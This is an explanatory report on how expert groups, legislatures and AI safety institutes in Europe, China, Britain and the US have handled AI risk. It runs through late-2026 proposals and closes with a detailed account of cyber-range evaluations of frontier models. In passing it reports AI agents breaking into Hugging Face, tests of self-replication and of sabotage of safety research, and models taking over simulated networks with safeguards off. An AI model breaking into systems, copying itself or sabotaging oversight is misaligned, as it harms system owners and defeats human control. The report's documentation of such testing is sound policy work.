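Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, attacked the guidelines in a newspaper article as soon as they appeared. He called them the best in the world on the subject but also "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", according to extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. He accused companies of "ethics washing", or holding long debates about ethics to delay laws.

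Metzinger's main evidence was how the group had treated his own work. He and Urs Bergmann, a machine learning expert at the online retailer Zalando, were responsible for drafting "red lines", things that nobody should do with AI in Europe. In a passage that Beppe (2022) reproduces from the article, Metzinger recalls that the group's chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, formerly of Nokia, gently asked him to remove the phrase "non-negotiable". Industry members and others who wanted a "positive vision" then insisted on removing "red lines" as well. Metzinger says that three of the red lines were deleted and the rest became "critical concerns". He told EUobserver that industry had given an ultimatum: "this word will not be in the document, or we are leaving."

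Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who had helped Metzinger draft text that the group did not use, shared Metzinger's disappointment. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom 2019), he quotes Metzinger's more balanced view that the principles were acceptable but the substance on long-term risks and concrete applications had been "destroyed".

Stefano Quintarelli, another member, answered on an Italian mailing list two days after publication, in messages preserved by Nardelli (2019). He called many of Metzinger's statements false and offensive. He wrote that the group had worked by consensus and voted only once, on a minor matter. Members had plenty of opportunity to object, he said, and once spent two hours changing a "must" to a "should". Anyone could have filed a dissent or refused to sign, but nobody did, including Metzinger. Quintarelli also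 said Metzinger had never raised his criticisms inside the group and had saved them for the press.

Metzinger's failure to use his right to dissent weakens his position, but it doesn't show that his account of the editing was wrong. When another subscriber asked Quintarelli whether the group had removed the two phrases as Metzinger described, he didn't deny it. He replied that he remembered members choosing the wording by consensus after a few minutes' discussion, with no recorded dissent. Metzinger had also made part of his complaint in public before the guidelines came out. On March 19, 2019, the last day of the group's final meeting, he presented slides at the European Parliament titled *AI at the service of society* (Metzinger, 2019), which stated that no non-negotiable red lines remained.

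Smuha answers that, under the final guidelines, some rights, such as human dignity, are still absolute, and developers should not proceed with a system in a given form if they can find no ethically acceptable trade-off. The group therefore kept a general prohibition but left each developer to decide when it applied, a decision that a list of red lines would have taken away from them.

Floridi replied to the critics in a scientific journal article, *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI*. He conceded that the guidelines were not very original, but argued that more than 70 competing sets of principles let companies choose whichever suited them, and that Europe now had one authoritative standard. He expected the guidelines to inform later legislation, and they did.

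### From guidelines to risk tiers

In June 2019 the same group published policy recommendations that asked the EU to consider binding rules for the "critical concerns", and compulsory record-keeping, audits and advance checks for systems that could significantly affect people's lives. Agence Europe's *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence* summarized the approach as risk-based governance, with stricter rules for more dangerous uses.

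The idea also came from Germany's Data Ethics Commission, an expert panel separate from the Bundestag's. That October, it proposed five levels of risk, with treatment ranging from no special rules to a complete ban. The European Commission cited that scheme in its White Paper of February 2020 but suggested only one special category, for high-risk uses. Many of its own experts were disappointed, according to Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*.

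In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, which sorted uses of AI into four tiers: banned uses, high-risk uses with heavy duties, uses where people must know that they are dealing with AI, and everything else, with almost no duties. EUobserver found that the high-risk rules drew on five of the group's seven requirements. The Commission left out environmental and social well-being because it considered them too vague for a law. The Act became law in 2024 and bans several of the uses that Metzinger had wanted to rule out.

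| Proposed red line | Ethics guidelines, 2019 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring of citizens by the state | A "critical concern" | Ban on scoring that leads to unjustified treatment |
| Identifying people by their faces | A "critical concern" | Ban on live police use in public places, with exceptions |
| AI that hides what it is | A "critical concern" | Duty to tell people |
| Autonomous weapons | A "critical concern" | No rule, since the Act exempts military systems |
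| AI that people can no longer understand and control | General requirement of human oversight | Human oversight of high-risk systems |

The strongest form of Metzinger's prediction was wrong, because the ethics debate did not prevent a law. The debate may have delayed one, since Klöver and Fanta reported that the group stopped discussing regulation in November 2018 for fear of missing the deadline for the guidelines.

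The expert group dissolved in 2020, and loss of control entered the EU's AI Act later, through rules for general-purpose models that legislators added after ChatGPT appeared. The risks they listed included problems of control and of alignment with human intent. They also gave the EU powers to inspect these models.

### France's Villani report and China's expert committee

In September 2017 French Prime Minister Édouard Philippe asked Cédric Villani, a member of parliament and Fields Medal-winning mathematician, to propose a national AI strategy. Villani and a small team finished in March 2018. He recommended that France concentrate on health, transport, the environment and defense, open up more data, set up interdisciplinary research institutes and create an ethics committee for digital technology.

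France acted on the report unusually quickly. President Emmanuel Macron promised €1.5 billion for AI the day after publication, and the country later set up four of the research institutes and a trial version of the ethics committee. The speed was probably due in large part to Villani's position: he belonged to Macron's party, the government had asked for a strategy it already wanted, and he had no other members to negotiate with.

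China's Ministry of Science and Technology set up a national expert committee on AI governance in early 2019, chaired by Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University. That June the committee issued eight principles for "responsible AI". Most of them, including fairness, privacy, safety and shared responsibility, resemble the European ones. In the last principle, "agile governance", the committee called for continuing research into the potential risks of more advanced AI, so that the technology would always develop in a way that benefits humanity.

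In 2021 the committee added ethical norms, which included keeping AI under human control and letting people stop a system at any time. The norms carried no penalties. China's first binding rules on algorithms came mainly from its internet regulator, so the committee's influence on them is hard to trace.

### Which bodies examined loss of control

Only the European expert group argued about loss of control at length. It cut most of the material on it because members disagreed about whether general AI was a realistic prospect and the group's rules called for consensus. The German method would have suited this dispute better, since a minority could have published its full reasoning beside the majority's. The European rules also allowed dissenting opinions, but a dissenting member had to refuse to sign the whole document, a drastic step for a disagreement over one section.

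The House of Lords committee briefly considered superintelligence, then set it aside to focus on problems people already had. China's committee wrote one sentence about future systems and told researchers to keep monitoring developments. Neither the Bundestag's commission nor Villani made loss of control a main subject. The German commission divided its work among six project groups, on business, government, health, work, transport and media, and Villani had been asked for a strategy. Both mandates focused on uses of AI that already existed or soon would, though neither excluded loss of control.

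The expert group's draft had treated the danger as remote for the usual reason, that all current AI was "domain-specific". On February 14, 2019, during one of the group's last meetings, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could translate, summarize and answer questions, mostly badly, without training for any of those tasks. The final guidelines, published less than two months later, called for regular assessments of long-term concerns but did not specify who should carry them out.

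## American proposals for a new AI commission, 2023 to 2026

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence closed more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The commission had set general AI aside and studied national security, so Congress had little advice on what to do about a public chatbot that could write essays and computer code. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful models. Two weeks later he and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

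In January 2023, Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California with a degree in computer science, wrote in The New York Times that AI frightened him. He thought Congress could not write a separate law for every use of AI, and he wanted a specialized agency because it could correct its mistakes faster than a legislature. But he doubted that Congress knew enough to design the agency, so he proposed that a commission first work out what the agency should regulate and by what standards.

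### The National AI Commission Act

Lieu introduced the National AI Commission Act on June 20, 2023, with Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, and Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii planned to introduce a Senate version. Each party would have chosen ten of the commission's 20 members, from computer science, civil society, industry, labor and government. The commission was to deliver an interim report after six months, a final report six months later and a follow-up a year after that.

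The sponsors gave the proposed commission three main jobs. It would review how federal agencies divided responsibility for AI and whether they had the capacity to handle it. It would recommend any new government structures that were needed. It would also design binding rules that varied with the risk of each use of AI, from minimal to unacceptable, much as the European Union's draft AI Act did. This mandate to regulate AI differed from that of the 2018 commission, which had been told to advance it.

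The bill came at a bad time and never received a committee vote. The day after Lieu introduced it, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic Senate majority leader, announced that he would hold a series of private forums on AI and hoped to have legislation within months. A commission that needed a year to report didn't fit that plan. The day after that, the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, which had received Lieu's bill, held a hearing on AI. The chairman said that ChatGPT and similar applications had "taken the world by storm", but that perhaps the most important question for Congress was how to support innovation.

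That October, eight House Republicans voted with the Democrats to remove Speaker Kevin McCarthy, leaving the House without a speaker for three weeks. Buck resigned in March 2024, and the bill died when the Congress ended in January 2025. By then both chambers had chosen quicker and less formal ways to study AI.

### An advisory committee, nine forums and a task force

The government already had a panel of outside advisers, the National AI Advisory Committee. Congress had ordered the commerce secretary to create it in the same defense act that adopted many of the security commission's early recommendations. Its 27 members, who came from companies, universities and nonprofits, first met in May 2022. They advised the president on matters such as competitiveness, the workforce and whether the government's AI program paid enough attention to ethics and safety. But Congress had written the committee's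 mandate in 2020. The committee could not compel companies to give it anything, and it was not designed to draft a system of regulation.

Schumer held nine forums between September and December 2023 with the Republican senators Mike Rounds and Todd Young and the Democratic senator Martin Heinrich. More than 60 senators came to the first to hear Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other executives. The public and press could not attend. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, objected to letting the heads of the largest companies advise Congress in private.

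One of the last forums was about long-term risk and had "doomsday scenarios" in its title. There the senators heard evidence on loss of control, which the earlier commission had barely covered, but they decided little about it. The Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate*, published in May 2024, asked committees to define general AI, estimate its likelihood and danger, and then develop a policy. This was work for a commission, and the committees had no new staff to do it. The senators were more definite about spending and endorsed the security commission's target.

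The House set up a task force of 24 members in February 2024, half from each party, led by Lieu and the California Republican Jay Obernolte. GZERO Media's *House launches bipartisan AI task force* reported that it would make broad recommendations but not write legislation. In December the task force published a 253-page report with 66 findings and 89 recommendations, according to Tech Policy Press' *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*. Its 15 chapters covered subjects such as privacy, health care, farming and energy, but none was about catastrophic risk or loss of control.

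Many of the recommendations were for further study. The law firm Steptoe's *Summary of the Bipartisan House Task Force Report on Artificial Intelligence* lists advice that Congress "study", "explore" or "focus on overseeing" various issues. This was partly deliberate. CRA's *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024) lists the principles that the members adopted, which included taking an "incremental approach" and leaving regulation to the agency responsible for each industry. An incremental approach makes sense for AI in farming or banking, where an agency can correct a mistake after seeing its effects, but it is a much worse fit for a risk that could be irreversible.

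The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, called the task force's work imperfect but valuable. In *Congress Should Renew the Bipartisan AI Task Force*, it argued that members and staff had spent countless hours learning a difficult subject together and that Congress would waste this effort by letting the group lapse. It wanted a permanent task force or a standing committee, but the House did not renew the task force. House Democrats later formed a Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, which, despite its name, is a group of legislators from one party. Nextgov's *New House commission to scrutinize AI's impact on the economy* said it would meet throughout 2026.

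### California's working group

A much smaller group in California had a more direct effect on the law. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic risks and to be able to shut them down. He said the bill lacked a solid basis in evidence and asked a group of experts to supply one. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state supreme court who ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

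The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version in June. The group relied on published research and on the history of other industries, including tobacco, whose companies had known about the harm from cigarettes long before the public did. It did no testing and had no power to demand documents. It concluded that the state should make AI companies disclose more, and that outsiders should be able to check the disclosures. It recommended protection for employees who report dangers, independent assessment of models, and a system for reporting harmful incidents. The group also wrote that the evidence of loss of control risks, and of models helping novices build weapons, had grown in the three months since the draft.

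Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after his veto. The largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They also may not punish employees who report safety concerns. The maximum penalty is $1 million for each violation. The legislature dropped a requirement for independent audits, so the law includes most of the disclosure the experts wanted but much less of the checking.

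The group succeeded for some of the same reasons as Cédric Villani in France. A governor who wanted its advice had asked for it, it had few leaders, and its question was fairly narrow. A legislator, Scott Wiener, also had a bill ready to incorporate its conclusions. No federal body had any of these advantages in 2025.

### The warnings of September 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the Office of Representative Whitesides, they asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing the automation of AI development if necessary. The worry is the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good described in 1965.

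In the same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Then, in the second week of September, people inside Anthropic warned that AI could end humanity. Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) describes the alarm this caused among legislators. On September 16, ten House members, seven Democrats and three Republicans, wrote to the leaders of both parties. The Office of Representative Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) quotes their request that Congress respond to "these warning shots before true catastrophes occur". They said committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan bills and that the House should take them up, but they did not ask for a commission. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports that some House Democrats also wanted Speaker Mike Johnson to delay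 the coming recess until Congress had passed safeguards.

Johnson thought the companies' fears were overstated. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he said, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He added that the country would lose its lead over China if it imposed a moratorium. Trump called the issue a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Two weeks later he announced that the top technology companies had signed an agreement to police themselves.

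Republicans were divided. Senator Thom Tillis rejected the word "hoax", though he wanted the industry to write the first rules. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed for a vote on their bill to have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers that include loss of control. Trahan and Obernolte's bill, the FRONTIER Act, resembles California's law and would require the largest developers to publish their safety plans, accept independent reviews and report incidents. Some advocates of AI safety dislike it because it would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest, proposing to ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’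 ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

Congress therefore lacked agreement more than it lacked ideas. Anyone proposing a commission had to consider whether it could produce that agreement or would only add another proposal.

### Baird's commission

Zoë Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, argued on October 23 that it could. Baird had advised the commerce secretary in the Biden administration and is a senior fellow at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington. She asked Congress to set up a bipartisan commission and give it six months to make its first report. It would answer four questions:

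- What is the federal government's role, what capabilities does it have, and which does it urgently need to build?
- What are the duties of companies that develop AI and of those that deploy it, and how should the government enforce them?
- How should developers, federal agencies and allied governments share information, so that regulators see risks before they cause harm?
- Which international alliances are most urgent, including agreements with China?

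She pointed out that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the government, belongs to an agency that develops voluntary standards and does not regulate. She wanted the commission to say plainly what the government needs instead and how fast it could build it. She also wanted Congress to immediately require independent reviewers inside the companies and a government safety review, without waiting for the commission.

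The members would be the leaders of the congressional committees on technology, commerce and national security, former officials, independent experts, and representatives of the public interest and the private sector, including AI developers. Committee chairs who help write the recommendations may be more willing to pass them. Germany's parliamentary study commission, which also combined legislators and outsiders, took more than two years.

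Baird's commission has little in common with the one Kissinger imagined in 2018, which would have asked "eminent thinkers" to develop a vision of how people should live with AI. She wants practical advice on agencies, audits and enforcement, gives no role to philosophers, and does not ask how AI affects human thought. Like Kissinger and Allison in 2023, she wants an understanding with China, and her members would be much closer to the former leaders they proposed.

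She also doesn't say what powers the commission would have. Much of the evidence on developers' conduct is inside the companies, and a commission without subpoena power would depend on what they chose to hand over. That might be enough to design an agency or a reporting system, but not to find out whether a company had understated a danger.

Baird argues that industries do not normally ask for their own regulation, so when one does, the debate over whether the government should act ought to be over. But a company may also support regulation because it hurts competitors. Philip Morris supported the 2009 law that put tobacco under federal regulation, and its smaller rivals complained that the law would protect its market share. The AI companies' warnings are good evidence that their staff are worried, but some rules would also help the largest companies keep out competitors. Baird's commission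 would also start from the premise that the danger is real, which the president and the speaker reject. Skipping that argument would save time but might lose her the Republican votes she needs.

### Do the precedents support her?

Baird cites two earlier commissions as proof that a commission can build consensus quickly when the world changes, but the record gives weaker support for the claim about speed.

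The Aspin-Brown Commission was named after its successive chairmen, Les Aspin and Harold Brown, both former defense secretaries. Congress created it in October 1994 to determine the role of American intelligence agencies after the Cold War, when some legislators wanted to abolish the CIA. Baird was one of its 17 members, although she does not mention this. The commission reported on March 1, 1996, seventeen months after its creation and more than six years after the Berlin Wall fell.

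Baird credits the Aspin-Brown commission with proposing to reorient the intelligence agencies toward threats such as terrorism before most Americans understood them. The commission did recommend a better coordinated effort against terrorism, but as one part of "global crime", which also included drug trafficking and organized crime. The government did not reorient the agencies. The political scientist Amy Zegart studied a dozen reports on intelligence and counterterrorism from the decade before the attacks of 2001, including this one. She found that of their 340 recommendations on the intelligence agencies, the government fully carried out 35 and took no action on 268. Aspin-Brown is therefore better evidence that a commission can identify a danger early than that the government will act on its recommendations.

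The 9/11 Commission is the stronger example because its advice became law. It published its report in July 2004, and that December Congress reorganized the intelligence agencies under a single director, as the commission had recommended. The outgoing Congress passed this law, although Baird writes that the ideas became law "in the new Congress". A later Congress passed a second law in 2007. Congress moved quickly once the report was out, but the first law still came more than three years after the attacks. The commission also had advantages that one on AI would lack. Nearly 3,000 people had died, their relatives lobbied in person, and nobody doubted that the attacks had happened.

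Her best evidence for a six-month report comes from a private task force. The Markle Foundation, which Baird then ran, convened the task force on national security in April 2002 and published its first report that October. The report recommended that agencies replace the rule of "need to know" with a duty to share information. The 9/11 Commission later drew on its design for a network, and Congress ordered the president to build a similar one. But unlike a government commission, a private foundation can choose members quickly and informally, without needing a statute or waiting for party leaders to fill seats.

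Baird does not mention the closest precedent, the National Security Commission on AI. Its members first met seven months after Trump signed the law creating it, and they published an interim report eight months later. If Congress created Baird's commission in January 2027 and it moved at the same pace, its first report would arrive in the spring of 2028. Baird hoped Congress would be ready to take up regulation by the spring of 2027, a year earlier.

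### A committee of legislators instead

In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the Center for American Progress, where Baird works, proposes a committee of Congress to deal with the danger of automated AI research. The Center considers this danger urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. The committee would focus mainly on this danger, which also worried the signers of the July statement, whereas Baird's commission would look at the whole system of regulation.

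A joint select committee consists of senators and representatives, so it can include outsiders only as witnesses or staff. Its powers depend on the text that creates it. Congress can give it subpoena power and even promise a vote on whatever bill it writes. No commission in the usual form is promised such a vote, and Kissinger never suggested anything like it.

Yet joint select committees have a poor record of agreeing. In 2011 Congress guaranteed one of them a vote on a plan to cut the federal deficit, but its 12 members failed to produce one. Congress created two more in 2018, on pensions and on its own budget process, and neither approved a set of recommendations. Each side in those old disputes knew what it would lose, but the parties' positions on automated AI research may still be flexible enough for a compromise.

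Several senators want a select committee of the Senate alone. Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, asked for a bipartisan one in September, according to Keith's *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* that Ruben Gallego of Arizona filed a resolution that month to create one with subpoena power over executives, their communications and their finances. On November 19, John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to the candidates for Senate Democratic leader, asking them to consider a committee with "the power and resources" to keep up with AI. In the letter, published by the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026), he also suggested they consider a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better versions of themselves. The Associated Press's *Senator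 proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) described a debate among Senate Democrats over the fastest way to set up safeguards.

| Proposal | Members | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Kissinger, 2018 | "Eminent thinkers" | A national vision for AI |
| National AI Commission Act, 2023 | 20 experts, half chosen by each party | How to regulate AI |
| Baird, 2026 | Legislators, former officials, experts, industry and the public interest | Federal capacity, developers' duties, information sharing, alliances |
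| Center for American Progress | Senators and representatives | Automated AI research |
| Gallego's resolution, 2026 | Senators | AI in general |

The committees have a large practical advantage because they don't need the president's approval. The Senate can create a select committee by its own resolution, and the two chambers can create a joint one by a resolution of both. A commission created by statute needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control on January 3, 2027. Hickenlooper expected them to hold as many as 56 Senate seats. Ending debate usually takes 60 votes, so they would still have to persuade a few Republicans. Baird's supporters could follow Elise Stefanik and put the commission into the annual defense act, which presidents rarely veto.

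It is less clear that a new committee would learn much that the existing ones could not. From January, Democratic chairs will have subpoena power, and *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists many investigations that the chairs plan, including some of AI companies. A select committee would mainly put this work in one place. That would have some value, since Faisal, citing New York Times reporting, blames part of the delay on committees fighting over who is in charge. But those committees would have to give up some of their jurisdiction.

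In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (2026), Max Moran argues that Congress needs staff more than another panel, and proposes rebuilding the technology office that it stopped funding in 1995. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) objects to the direction of the debate, contrasting an alliance of progressives and populists that would slow AI down with a bipartisan coalition of pragmatists that would speed up its adoption. A commission could serve either group, depending on who appointed its members.

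### The other bills

The most developed commission bill of 2026 is about the economy. Senators Mark Warner and Mike Rounds introduced the Economy of the Future Commission Act, and Obernolte and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, followed with a House version. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reports that legislators and experts would study jobs, education, federal use of AI and competitiveness. They would have to give Congress a forecast of AI's effects within seven months and proposals for laws within 13. The bill has sponsors from both parties in both chambers, probably partly because supporting it doesn't require accepting that AI might be catastrophic. Because the bill doesn't rest on that premise, the commission would add little on loss of control.

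According to Congress Docket's *S. 2604*, another bill would have required the defense secretary to set up an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee of senior Pentagon officials and officers. Congress included a version in the defense act for fiscal year 2026, renamed the AI Futures Steering Committee. The government therefore has a body with general AI in its mandate, but it is internal to the Pentagon, and its members work for a department that wants to use the technology.

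By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the bills for an outside commission on AI and no general law on frontier models. Neither chamber had created a select committee. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list that runs to February, shows one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which covers intimate images published without consent, including fakes made with AI.

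## National AI safety institutes and how they test models

Most of the commissions described so far learned about AI by asking people, and even the National Security Commission on AI never tested a system itself. In 2023 Britain and the United States began hiring engineers at permanent AI safety institutes to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

An institute answers narrower questions than a commission does. Its testers can find out whether a model can break into a computer network, but a legislature can't learn from the result who should pay for the damage.

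### Britain's institute

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, promised £100 million for a taskforce on the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had written about the danger of racing to build superhuman AI, became its chair in June. By September it was called the Frontier AI Taskforce. It needed no statute, so it could start recruiting quickly.

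Sunak explained in a speech that October that only the companies were testing their models, and he did not want to rely on them "marking their own homework". A week later he hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. At the summit, several governments and leading AI companies also agreed that governments should help test models before release. The agreement was voluntary, and Britain has not replaced it with a law.

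The AI Security Institute had added 23 researchers and begun testing unreleased models by February 2024, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*. The institute says it now has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, and priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. It tested more than 30 systems in its first two years and summarized the results in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025.

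In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government wanted it to concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept studying loss of control under the new name. In April 2025 it published RepliBench, a set of tests of whether a model could copy itself onto other computers, and in April 2026 it reported on whether models would sabotage research on AI safety.

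### The American center

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, and two days later Vice President Kamala Harris announced a US AI Safety Institute. It became part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and voluntary technical standards. In August 2024 the institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The US and British institutes then jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the companies released them.

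Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. In June 2025 his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, converted the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It would still test for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it would also assess foreign AI systems and resist foreign regulation of American ones. The center renegotiated its two agreements to fit the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026 it also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

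The center therefore had agreements with most of the leading American developers, but very little money. Congress allotted it up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts that at about an eighth of the British institute's budget. The center hired a director in April 2026, and the administration fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

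In September, Trump decided that the government should call AI "Super Intelligence", as TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports. The center soon became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

Jay Obernolte, who co-led the House task force on AI, wants to establish the center in law. A commerce secretary can currently reorganize it at will, as Lutnick did. The House science committee approved Obernolte's bill unanimously in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename the center again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Obernolte called the money "insufficient". He proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how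 much the center needed. An authorization only sets a ceiling, and Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

### One evaluation, from access to publication

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. One example is the British institute's test of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026.

The institute needs the developer's permission to test a model before release, and it works with Anthropic and OpenAI under voluntary arrangements. The American agreements of May 2026 cover testing before and after release, and developers may supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Testers want to know what a model could do without its safeguards because a model that refuses to hack may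 still be able to. Someone may later find a way around the refusal or steal a copy of the model.

The UK AI Security Institute's main subjects are cybersecurity, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behavior, the strength of safeguards and influence on people, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025). The institute published a cybersecurity test of Mythos Preview. Hacking is the easiest of these dangers to measure, because the model either gets the protected file or does not. Nobody can safely ask a model to help build a real biological weapon, so testers infer the danger from knowledge tests and harmless laboratory work. In these tests, models were beating PhD-level researchers on scientific knowledge and helping non-experts succeed at difficult lab work, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security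 Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

The institute began with "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. Each puzzle tests a single skill, but a real attacker has to combine many, so the institute then tested the model on a cyber range, a simulated network that the model attacks from start to finish.

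This range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. An attacker who is already inside needs 32 steps to take it over completely. The testers gave each model up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network. It succeeded in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

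With only ten attempts, a model that succeeds three times could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The result shows that Mythos Preview could do this, but only roughly how often.

The institute estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, but it did not report testing the model against a human team. Sometimes the gap between model and human is so large that a rough estimate is enough. Digital Today reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved a puzzle about the inner workings of a program in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, while an expert might need 12 hours.

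The institute also measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability, where length is the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which would nearly triple it in a year. By February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, which would mean almost sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

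The institute tells developers about the weaknesses it finds so that they can fix them, ideally before release. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament in March that the institute's tests had found "a large number of AI model vulnerabilities" (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer). This may be the institute's most useful work, but outsiders can seldom check it because neither the institute nor the developers publish every flaw and fix.

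The institute published its scores for Mythos Preview within weeks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* is fairly frank about the test's limits. The simulated company had no security staff defending it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. Mythos Preview also failed on a second range that included industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the result is not evidence of how well it could attack the equipment.

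### Two more results from 2026

In July the British and American testers jointly examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released the model on July 16, so the testers did not need an agreement for early access. The company planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, by July 27. After that, anyone with enough computing power could run a private copy that no government could recall. The testers published their first results on July 23, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

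They used The Last Ones and a public set of 41 tasks based on real flaws in software that powers the Chrome browser.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the best earlier open model | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in The Last Ones (of 32) | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Browser tasks that ended with full control of the target (of 41) | 0 | Not stated | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 was clearly behind, but it took over the whole simulated network in one of its ten attempts, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The American models had their safeguards switched off for the comparison, but their public versions have them on.

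The testers also placed the models on a common scale of ability, using a method inspired by the one examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. On this scale, 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten:

new odds = old odds × 10^(points gained ÷ 400)

A model that solves half of the tasks at a given level has odds of 1 to 1. A gain of 400 points raises its odds to 10 to 1, which means it solves about 91% of them. Kimi K3's place on the scale is less certain than the others' because it is based only on the browser tasks. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the testers could run.

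The other result, from December 1, is more alarming. After Mythos Preview, the British institute had built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute reported that both OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, without human help and with their safeguards off. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had failed every time.

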